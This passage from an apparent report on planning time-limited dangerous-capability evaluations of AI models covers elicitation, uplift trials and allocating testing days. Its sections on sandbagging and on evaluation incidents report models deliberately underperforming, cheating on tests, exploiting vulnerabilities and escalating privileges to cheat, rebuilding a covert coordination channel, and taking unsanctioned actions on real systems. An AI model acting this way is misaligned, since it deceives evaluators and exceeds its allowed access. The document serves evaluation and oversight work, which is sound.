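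In a small test, that split might leave too few tasks for scoring, such as 12 out of 60. With three attempts at each and the task variances from the earlier 60-task example, the standard error would be 12.4 points, compared with 6.4 if the team scored 45 tasks and kept 15 for practice. A small team should probably reserve most of its best tasks for scoring and write extra practice tasks before access begins. The extra tasks need similar difficulty and tools but can be less sensitive, which makes them easier to share with an engineer who has no clearance.

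The practice tasks can also help the team decide when to stop. Here is an illustrative record of five rounds, each with five automatically graded attempts at 20 practice tasks:

| Round | Change | Practice score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic setup | 10% |
| 2 | Repaired tools | 22% |
| 3 | Larger token budget | 38% |
| 4 | New prompt | 41% |
| 5 | Revised scaffold | 42% |

The last two changes added 4 points. With 100 attempts in each round, the standard error of that gain is up to 6.9 points, so the true gain could plausibly be as high as 13 points (4 + 1.28 × 6.9). A team can reasonably stop when the current score plus this upper estimate is below the threshold. Here the sum is 55 percent, so a team would stop if its threshold were 60 percent and continue if it were 50. Because the practice score is uncertain, the team still needs the scored tasks to establish how far the model is from the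 threshold.

This rule assumes that the next two changes will help no more than the last two did. A different kind of method could help more, as the larger budget did in round 3. The team should therefore try every feasible method once before applying the rule, and set a maximum number of days in advance. If time runs out while the score is still climbing, the team should report that and treat the result as a lower bound. It can also stop once the model is clearly over the threshold, since a higher score wouldn't change the decision.

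McFadyen and colleagues use a more specific measure for token budgets:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth of less than 1 point weak. That threshold is very strict for a small test. AISI's 71 cyber tasks with five runs each make 355 runs. One extra success in the second half of the budget then gives growth of 0.9 points, and two give 1.9. With 40 runs, a single late success gives 8.3. A small team can instead look for late successes. If there are any, it should raise the token limit for the tasks that still fail. If there are none, it has some evidence that the limit is high enough, but not much if few runs succeeded.

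### One scaffold or several

A shared scaffold saves evaluator time and makes models easier to compare. McFadyen and colleagues used one for all five of their main benchmarks, so differences between models were less likely to come from differences in software. They accepted that their results would only be a lower bound on what the models could do.

Domains can share a scaffold well when they need the same tools and the same kind of work. Written questions in biology and chemistry can usually share one that searches documents, runs calculations and drafts an answer. The team can test it on older models before the access window, then change only the instructions and reference material. But a cyber agent needs a command line and an isolated network, and a manipulation test needs long conversations with real or simulated people. Using the same scaffold for these tests would save little work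 and might lower the scores.

Transcripts can show whether a domain needs its own scaffold. *AgentXploit* sorted 29 failures by the stage where they occurred. In five of them, the attack had to reach the system by an indirect route, and the agent never found the route. Whenever it found one in other attempts, it completed the attack. A team that sees such a pattern should work on the stage that fails, because improving the others would add nothing.

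A team with 90 person-days rarely has time to build more than one new scaffold. It should start with the shared scaffold in every domain and build a custom one only for a domain where the model is close to the threshold and its failures have a common, fixable cause. If earlier models failed in the same way, the team can build the custom scaffold before access to the new model begins. It should still do some runs with the shared scaffold, because otherwise it can't tell how much of a rise in scores came from the new model and how much from the custom scaffold.

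### Models that hide what they can do

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, better prompts or more tokens may not improve its score.

Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging in limited time. One team trained five models, two of which hid abilities under test conditions. Another team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, prompting the models and examining their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The total of 240 person-hours is 30 person-days, a third of the illustrative team's budget.

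Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. One correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. The demonstration had to come from the kind of task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks, or only against refusals, didn't work. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can take the demonstration from their practice tasks, as long as these closely resemble the scored ones.

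Other methods change what happens inside the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven models trained to answer correctly only after a password. Setting a few internal signals to the values they take when the model answers honestly recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost performance. Adding random noise to the models failed, and the new method didn't work on a kind of lock that keeps rerouting the model's internal signals. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, switched off selected components in four models instructed to underperform. This recovered some of the hidden ability, though the amount varied by model, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

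Both methods need white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so many of them couldn't use either method. The evidence also comes from models that researchers had trained or told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be harder to elicit than one with a password. The model's written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, but evaluators can't count on that. Even after fine-tuning, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if other signs suggest that the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

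## Testing with realistic users and conditions

A model that performs as well as it can in a test may still do better or worse when people use it for real work. Military testers know this gap well. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares developmental and operational test results for 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004, and notes that operational tests tend to give considerably lower reliability estimates than late developmental tests.

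The Pentagon's test office evaluated 52 systems for Congress between 2006 and 2011. According to the National Research Council, half of them missed their reliability thresholds, and the office judged 30 percent unsuitable, meaning too hard to keep working and support in the field. The Pentagon canceled none of them. Major systems had met their reliability requirements in 41 percent of operational tests from 1985 to 1990, but in only 20 percent from 1996 to 2000.

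These failure rates don't measure the gap, because a system that failed its operational test may have done badly in development too. A Defense Science Board task force mainly blamed poor engineering. It found that over about 15 years, programs had largely stopped the practice of steadily finding and fixing reliability faults during development. The comparison of 44 Army systems is better evidence that the type of test matters.

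The council lists four likely causes of the gap. None of them is specific to weapons, so the right-hand column adapts them to AI models:

| Weakness of developmental tests | Equivalent in tests of AI models |
|---|---|
| Highly trained people operate the system | Experts write the questions, in terms a novice wouldn't know |
| There are no enemy systems or countermeasures | Nobody tries to detect or stop the attack |
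| Operators often know what will happen next | The task states the problem and supplies the files |
| Simulations replace some functions | A grader scores a written plan that nobody carries out |

Question sets and short exercises usually have most of these weaknesses. Long tasks and simulated networks require the model to work out the steps itself, and uplift studies add real users. Realistic conditions usually make a weapon perform worse, but they can change an AI model's results in either direction. A novice may get little help from a model that answers questions well, while a skilled team may accomplish more with it than anyone would expect from its benchmark scores.

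Tests of weapons that contain AI also need realistic users. CSIS notes that the Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS wants independent evaluators to check whether that judgment remains meaningful when AI ranks threats and shortens the time for decisions. That requires watching officers use the software under time pressure, not just testing the software.

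### From single exercises to simulated networks

By late 2025, the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 9 percent two years earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also tested models on a simulated network, where an attacker must find nine flags to complete a multi-step attack. In the published results, which cover the first three flags, models increasingly found the easiest one, but success rates on the other two remained low.

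The results differ partly because an attack can fail at any step. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing each of nine steps completes all nine only 0.2 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes all nine 39 percent of the time. Results on a whole network can therefore stay near zero while exercise scores improve, then rise quickly. Some models have since finished The Last Ones, the institute's 20-hour simulated attack, when given enough tokens. The calculation is a rough guide, since steps differ in difficulty and an agent that fails at one may find another route.

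Evaluators with little time can start some runs partway through the network attack. If every run from the beginning fails at step three, the team learns nothing about steps four to nine. A human attacker might be able to do step three without help, and starting other runs at step four shows what the model could do for that attacker.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows that models can also do more on real networks than a test is meant to measure. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarizes, models in a cyber evaluation exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved between systems to get information that helped them cheat. The evaluation's score would have recorded only whether they solved its tasks.

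### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

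Participants had five tasks that together resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

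Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without models (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without.

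The intermediate results were more favorable to the models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it's weaker evidence than a planned one, but it uses much more of the data than a count of the nine people who finished.

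Participants with access to models still rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. Forty percent of these participants never uploaded an image to a model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, and novices may have been unable to spot the errors.

People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But the UK AI Security Institute found in its own laboratory studies that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone who is struggling may ask more questions, and so may someone who is unusually determined.

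The trial's results surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 27 percent of participants with access to models and 12 percent of those without to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once respondents had seen the result and each other's estimates. Respondents also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the probability of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

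These results are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The internet-only result will probably stay useful for longer, because researchers running later trials can use it to estimate how often novices succeed without AI.

### Written tasks and skilled teams

Models help novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

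In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54 percent, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

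Earlier studies found much less benefit from using a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit over the internet. In a RAND exercise, attack plans were no more viable when people had help from a language model. Models have improved greatly since then, but the earlier studies also used different tasks, so the change in results doesn't measure how much the models improved.

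Some of the strongest evidence that models can help skilled people comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each teamed up with an expert in using language models. Each team designed a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

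Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model erased the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to be sure. If the ranking had been random, generalists would have had a 20 percent chance of taking the top two places (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how the teams would have compared without it. The estimate of working days is the graders' judgment and didn't come from a comparison group.

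In a second Anthropic study, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad performer could change the result substantially.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
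| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, computer tasks | Novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| UK AI Security Institute, written protocols | Non-experts | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Anthropic, chemistry | 10 chemists | 3 of the 10 had internet only | Significant uplift reported |
| Anthropic, crop disease | 6 two-person teams | None without the model | Generalists took the top two places |

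The contrast between novices and specialists is clearest in molecular cloning. The novices in Active Site's trial struggled to get correct cloning advice. When OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, GPT-5 proposed improvements to a cloning protocol over several rounds of real experiments and introduced a new mechanism. GPT-5 was newer than most of the models in the trial and had a different task, but the company could also test each suggestion and give the model the results.

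Laboratory equipment could narrow the gap between knowledge and practice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In one physical check, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot, though one success is little evidence of how often this would work. A person with access to such a robot may not need the manual skills that the Active Site novices lacked, so a trial in an ordinary laboratory could understate how much a model would help that person.

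### The golden crew

A "golden crew" is a hand-picked team of expert operators. Its results show the most a system can do. Ordinary soldiers will usually get less out of the same equipment, so the results mislead people who take them as the expected performance.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to know the most a model can do, so they have good reason to use a golden crew of highly skilled users. But they should report this, and they need less skilled users if the developer's threshold concerns novices. As METR (2026) explains in a post on the Active Site trial, an uplift study measures both a model's ability and people's ability to use it. A poor result could come from limits in either.

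*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose they score 20, 80 and 50 percent. The model has raised people's scores by a factor of 2.5, but people using it still score well below the model alone. Better user training or a simpler interface might then raise the risk without any change to the model. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices using the models scored lower than the models did alone.

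Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. If someone succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio could easily be due to luck. If 16 people are split evenly between the two groups and only one succeeds, there is a 50 percent chance that this person was in the group with the model, even if the model makes no difference. Evaluators should report the number of successes in each group along with the ratio.

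Anthropic found that Mythos 5's help in chemistry increased with the user's expertise, and that performance fell quickly when users didn't steer the model well. It gave this as one reason for judging that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The argument is weak, because that threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could recruit both scientists and people who are good at using models. Anthropic's main reasons are more persuasive, namely that the model rarely came up with new approaches that worked and often carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them.

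Averages can hide novices who use a model unusually well. Suppose one novice in 50 could use a model as well as an expert. A group of 77 novices would have a 21 percent chance of including none of these people (0.98⁷⁷), and one or two would barely change the average. A released model may reach many thousands of them. Evaluators can look for these users by examining the best results separately and giving the participants who achieved them more time or harder tasks.

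A small study also needs groups of similar skill. If two of eight participants are much better than the rest, a random split into equal groups puts both in the same group 43 percent of the time. The National Research Council suggested in its 1998 report that testers use a pretest to balance the groups. Evaluators can rank participants on a short practice task, pair those with adjacent ranks, and randomly assign one person from each pair to use the model.

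### Cost and the risk of detection

People who plan an attack don't always choose the most powerful method. In *Sandpaper Socks* (2025), a talk on operational factors in AI evaluations, Shoemaker argues that a terrorist group might prefer a less effective weapon if it made detection less likely. She calls scientific performance necessary but not sufficient for measuring real risk. Shoemaker works for Frontier Design, the company behind Anthropic's crop disease exercise.

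Suppose a complex plan has a 40 percent chance of working technically but only a 10 percent chance of going undetected, so its overall chance of success is 4 percent. A simpler plan with a 15 percent chance of working technically and a 60 percent chance of going undetected would succeed 9 percent of the time. A test that scored only technical feasibility would rate help with the complex plan as more dangerous, although the simpler plan is more than twice as likely to succeed.

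Frontier Design puts counterterrorism and crime specialists into small teams with scientists, so that they have to settle such trade-offs together. It has also asked novelists and film professionals for ideas the specialists might miss. This may produce a wider range of plans, but Shoemaker gives no data on whether teams with novelists find more realistic threats. Anthropic included an operational expert in each of the five teams in its biological scenario trial. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

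In a cyber test, evaluators can record cost and detection more directly. A simulated network can run ordinary monitoring software and log every alarm the model sets off, and the team can report how many attacks succeeded without triggering one. If the network has no monitoring, the result applies only to unmonitored targets.

Detection also limits the value of retrying. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt had a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If 5 percent of attempts are detected and detection forces the attacker to stop, that chance falls to about 28 percent. An attacker who can practice on a private copy of the target avoids much of this risk, so the lower figure doesn't apply to every threat.

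A model that saves an expert three weeks of work may change little for a state program but make an attack affordable for a small group. Evaluators should therefore decide before a human study starts what money, equipment and time participants have, and what would count as getting caught. If they leave these choices to the graders, two graders may give the same plan very different scores.

### When a study takes longer than the access window

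The Active Site trial lasted nearly twice as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, and four frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR reports that preparing and running it took four people more than a year. At 220 working days a year, that is about 900 person-days, ten times the illustrative team's budget of 90.

Evaluators running a smaller study can obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, write the tasks and train the graders before they get the new model. The internet-only group can also finish its work by then, because it doesn't need the model. For example, in a two-day exercise with 20 people, the team could randomly assign ten to an internet-only session in the month before access and the other ten to a later session with the model.

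This arrangement is less reliable than running both groups together, since participants may talk to each other or search engines may change between sessions. Graders might also become stricter, which evaluators can prevent by mixing the work from both groups before grading, as Active Site did with its laboratory samples. Evaluators also need a backup plan in case the developer moves the access window and participants can no longer come.

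Using an earlier model as a stand-in allows a longer study. If the older model gives people substantial help, its successor probably does too, but the successor might help even if the older model doesn't. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos 5 on an earlier helpful-only version, though it used the final model for the crop disease exercise. It expected the two versions' risky abilities to be broadly similar but didn't compare them directly. Running a few of the same automated tasks on both versions would have been a useful check.

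Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to learn how the two are related. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is high. This would be very useful when testing time is short, but it needs many comparable trials, and few exist so far. Three trials are too few to separate the effects of five benchmarks. Experts' overestimates of the Active Site results also show how uncertain it can be to predict laboratory results from benchmark scores.

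Small expert exercises fit most easily into the evaluation window, but their results are noisy. *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, reports a virology trial in which plans by people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than its predecessor, but differences between participants could plausibly explain the result too. Such exercises are better for learning how a model helps and where the plans break down than for measuring uplift precisely.

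| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit and test the comparison group early | Tests the new model with real users | Only short tasks fit, and the release date may move |
| Use an earlier model | Allows a long study before access begins | Can't rule out that the new model helps more |
| Run a small expert exercise | Gives detailed results within days | Few participants and often no comparison group |
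| Test after release | Allows a full trial of the released model | People may misuse the model before the results arrive |

METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, while benchmarks cover the releases in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. The proposal works only if the developer can strengthen its safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. For a model with open weights, the trial has to come before release. METR also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months.

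The National Research Council describes an operational test as only a snapshot of reliability and recommends collecting data on how systems perform in the field. AI developers could give evaluators records of how people use a released model, with personal details removed. Evaluators could then replay some opening questions from novices on the next model to see how well it answers people who don't know the technical terms. Replaying questions can't replace a trial with real users, because different answers would have led to different follow-up questions.

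### Realism and containment

Making a cyber test as realistic as possible risks damaging real systems. After the incident at Hugging Face, CSIS argued that safe tests shouldn't fully reproduce real networks. It also cited a timeline in which models still in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

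In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Such limits reduce the chance of harm, but they also make tests less realistic, because most attackers have internet access. Without it, a model can't look up recent software flaws, download a missing tool or read about its target, so its score may fall for reasons that wouldn't apply after release.

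When a model is tested offline, evaluators can make up for some of the missing internet access with a saved copy of useful web pages, a local store of software packages and imitation versions of common online services. The copy will always leave something out, and evaluators may unintentionally help the model by saving only pages that are relevant to the task. Including many irrelevant pages makes the search more realistic. In an uplift study, participants can search the web themselves on a separate computer and paste in what they find, so the model never connects to the internet. That takes more of their time and doesn't work for an agent that needs hundreds of searches.

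Evaluators can estimate how much restricting internet access lowers scores by testing an older model with the saved copy of websites and comparing the results with its scores from earlier tests with live access. If the older model's success rate drops from 40 to 25 percent, a low score from the new model deserves less confidence. The loss may be larger for a more capable model, because it can make better use of what it finds online. When the result is close to a threshold, evaluators can ask the developer to approve a few supervised runs with access to a short list of websites, and use them to retest tasks the model failed for lack of information.

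## A fifteen-day plan worked through

A team of six evaluators with fifteen working days has 90 person-days. They set aside 10 for setup and repairs, 60 for testing, 10 for analysis and reporting, and 10 as a reserve. They use the domain values from the earlier ranking: 6 for cyberattack, 4 for manipulation, 2 for chemical weapons, and 0 for biological weapons, where the developer has already committed to full safeguards. These numbers are illustrative, and the plan assumes that the team wrote and debugged its tests before access began.

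The domain values are for perfect tests. To divide the 60 days, the team also needs a rough idea of how quickly testing finds a danger.

### How quickly testing finds a danger

Suppose a model really is over its threshold in some domain. The plan assumes that the chance of finding this out after d person-days of testing there is

1 − exp(−d/10)

Ten person-days give a 63 percent chance, 20 give 86 percent and 30 give 95 percent, so each extra day adds less than the one before.

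US Navy analysts used this curve in the 1940s to plan searches for submarines. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives it by assuming that a searcher moves at random over the sea. Each short stretch of the route has the same small chance of passing close enough to detect the target, so the chance of missing it on every stretch shrinks exponentially as the route gets longer. The searcher never reaches certainty, because the route keeps crossing water already searched. Similarly, an evaluator's tenth prompt often tests much the same thing as the first nine.

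That makes the curve plausible for AI testing, but the figure of 10 person-days is invented, and the shape may be wrong too. The exponential curve is mathematically convenient but had already caused problems in other kinds of search. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) considered it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw "definite drawbacks in others". Engler gives oil exploration as an example.

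The curve makes the first day in a domain the most productive, but a team evaluating a model may spend that day getting its tools to work. The curve also climbs toward 100 percent, whereas a team with a low token limit may never find some dangers, however many days it spends.

### Dividing the 60 days

With this curve, d days of testing in a domain with value v are worth v × (1 − exp(−d/10)). One more day adds about

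(v/10) × exp(−d/10)

The team has the best split when an extra day would add the same amount in every domain that gets any time. Biological weapons have a value of 0 and get nothing. For the other three, the solution is

d = 20 + 10 × ln(v/3.63)

where 20 is an equal share of the 60 days and 3.63 is the geometric mean of the three values, the cube root of 2 × 6 × 4. This gives about 14 days for chemical weapons, 25 for cyber and 21 for manipulation.

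The result is easier to follow if the team assigns the days one at a time. The first four go to cyber, which reduces the remaining value there from 6 to 4. Cyber and manipulation then share about 14 days, until the remaining value in each is 2. Chemical testing becomes equally worthwhile only then, after about 18 days, and the three domains share the remaining 42 days equally.

| Plan | Chemical | Cyber | Manipulation | Biological | Expected value |
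|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over four domains | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 9.3 |
| Equal split over three domains | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Calculated split | 14 | 25 | 21 | 0 | 10.5 |

Nearly 90 percent of the improvement comes from dropping the biological test, which can't change the decision. Calculating the split adds only about 0.15, less than the likely error in the inputs. If the team had mixed up the chemical and manipulation values, for instance, its calculated split would really be worth 10.3, slightly less than an equal split over three domains. Evaluators should therefore spend more time establishing which results the developer would act on than refining the split.

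The zero for biology applies only to capability tests. In an earlier example, testing biological safeguards had a value of 10. If nobody else is doing that work, the same rule assigns it about 23 days and leaves 17 for cyber, 13 for manipulation and 7 for chemical weapons. The plan below assumes that a specialist biosecurity group is testing the safeguards.

### The schedule

The team consists of a cyber specialist, a chemist, a researcher who studies persuasion, two engineers, and a statistician who leads the evaluation.

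| Days | Person-days | Work | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setup 6 | Connect the model, run known solutions through the system, check containment, send questions to the developer | Whether to ask for more time because access isn't working |
| 2–3 | Cyber 5, manipulation 3, chemical 2, repairs 2 | Quick screening tests in all three domains | Whether to revise the domain values |
| 4–6 | Cyber 8, manipulation 6, chemical 3, repairs 1 | Elicitation on practice tasks, then the first scored runs | Which tests already have a clear answer |
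| 7–9 | Cyber 7, manipulation 6, chemical 4, repairs 1 | Main scored runs, and short sessions with users for manipulation | Which results to retest, after asking the developer which checkpoint is final |
| 10–12 | Manipulation 6, cyber 5, chemical 5, analysis 2 | Longer runs and expert reading for results near a threshold | When to end ordinary testing |
| 13–14 | Reserve 10, analysis 2 | Repeats on a new checkpoint, or more tests in the most uncertain domain | Which results go into the report |
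| 15 | Analysis 6 | Final checks, and the report to the developer | – |

The three specialists each work on their own domain from day 2 to day 12, which gives each domain 11 specialist days. The engineers supply the remaining 14 days for cyber and the remaining 3 for chemical weapons. The statistician and the engineers supply the remaining 10 for manipulation.

If the team followed the calculation strictly, it would start chemical testing only after using about 18 testing days. The schedule starts it on day 2 because the chemical value is a guess, and two days of screening might show that the guess is badly wrong. By the end of day 9, the team has used 44 testing days: 20 on cyber, 15 on manipulation and 9 on chemical weapons. This is within a day of the calculated split for that total.

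The team also runs an older model on the same tasks for comparison. The National Research Council advises weapon testers to vary which system goes first, at random or in a balanced order, so that a change in the weather doesn't favor one of them. In model evaluations, slow servers and software repairs can have the same effect. If all the older model's runs happen in the first week and all the new model's in the second, the effect of a repair between them could be mistaken for a rise in capability.

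Suppose the new model is clearly over its cyber threshold by the end of day 6. More cyber tests won't change the decision, so the team can move the 12 unused cyber days to other tests. The rule would raise manipulation to 27 days in total and chemical weapons to 20. In practice, some of the extra days would achieve less than the formula predicts, because the cyber specialist can't judge a chemistry transcript.

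If the team has found nothing anywhere by the end of day 9, it should also adjust the plan slightly. A model can be over the threshold in several domains or in none, so finding nothing in cyber doesn't change how likely the model is to be over the threshold in chemistry. In a Navy search for a single submarine, by contrast, finding nothing makes every unsearched stretch of sea more likely to contain it, and Engler reports that the best split of the remaining effort stays the same as in the original plan.

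The probability that the model is over its threshold therefore needs a separate update for each domain. After those 44 days without a finding, it falls from 40 to 13 percent for manipulation, from 30 to about 5 percent for cyber, and from 2 to 0.8 percent for chemical weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the losses of 10, 20 and 100 gives remaining values of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8. Of the last 16 testing days, about 7 should then go to manipulation, 6 to cyber and 3 to chemical weapons, instead of the scheduled 6, 5 and 5.

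### How evaluators have spent their windows

METR follows a similar sequence when it measures the length of software tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first set up access and learn how the model behaves, then choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They run each scored task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, then review the suspicious runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but broken infrastructure or faulty tasks often force restarts. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

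That is for one set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR gives calendar time rather than staff time, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 10 person-days could easily be too few for setup and repairs across three domains.

Reviewing runs can also change the main result. In its two-week evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR used a software monitor that flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them. METR measured the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50 percent success rate. Counting the 14 runs as failures, fewer than 4 percent of the total, cut that length from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a cyber team that leaves no time for reading transcripts will probably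 report some successes that weren't real.

Cyber tests also need supervision. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI carried out 122 test runs from July 25 to 28, 2026, which included a weekend, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The fifteen-day plan spans two weekends, and if the team leaves agents running over the weekends, someone who can stop the agents has to be on call.

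The largest difference between the plan and these accounts is that the plan covers more domains. METR didn't assess persuasion or misuse, including biological and chemical weapons. It also left out the risk of a model sabotaging work inside an AI laboratory, which it had covered for GPT-5. The outside specialists who tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI also each kept to one domain, but used several kinds of test. In biology, SecureBio combined knowledge questions, agent tasks, refusal tests and manual evaluation. In cyber, Irregular ran three sets of challenges, from short exercises to attacks on real software.

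Startup costs may explain part of this. Suppose the team finds nothing in its first three person-days in any domain because it is still adapting its tools. With 60 testing days, covering three domains is still better than covering only cyber and manipulation, by 10.0 to 9.3. Outside evaluators with less time or fewer staff have more reason to specialize.

OpenAI also prioritizes the two kinds of weapon differently. It concentrates its own tests on biology, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for chemistry too. If a developer's precautionary safeguards already cover both, the chemical test in this plan has no value either. The 60 days would then go to cyber (about 32) and manipulation (about 28).

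### Five days instead of fifteen

AISI's *Optimal stopping* observes that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. In a five-day window, the same team has 30 person-days. Setup and reporting don't shrink in proportion, so suppose they and a small reserve take half, leaving 15 person-days for testing.

The rule now gives cyber 9.5 days, manipulation 5.5 and chemical weapons none, because chemical testing becomes worthwhile only after about 18 days. The expected value is 5.4, about half that of the longer plan, with a quarter of the testing time. An equal split would yield 4.7 over three domains and 3.8 over four. The calculated split beats the equal three-way split by 14 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the longer plan, so careful allocation matters more when time is short.

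Chemical weapons only just miss out. Another day on cyber or manipulation would add 0.23, and a first day on chemical weapons would add 0.20. The original chemical value came from a 2 percent chance of changing the decision and a loss of 100. If the loss were above about 116, the rule would give the domain some time. These are the allocations under other assumptions, in person-days:

| Assumption | Cyber | Manipulation | Chemical | Biological |
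|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical loss of 300 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Chemical loss of 1,000 | 1.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| At least 3 days for chemical weapons | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| At least 3 days for every domain | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

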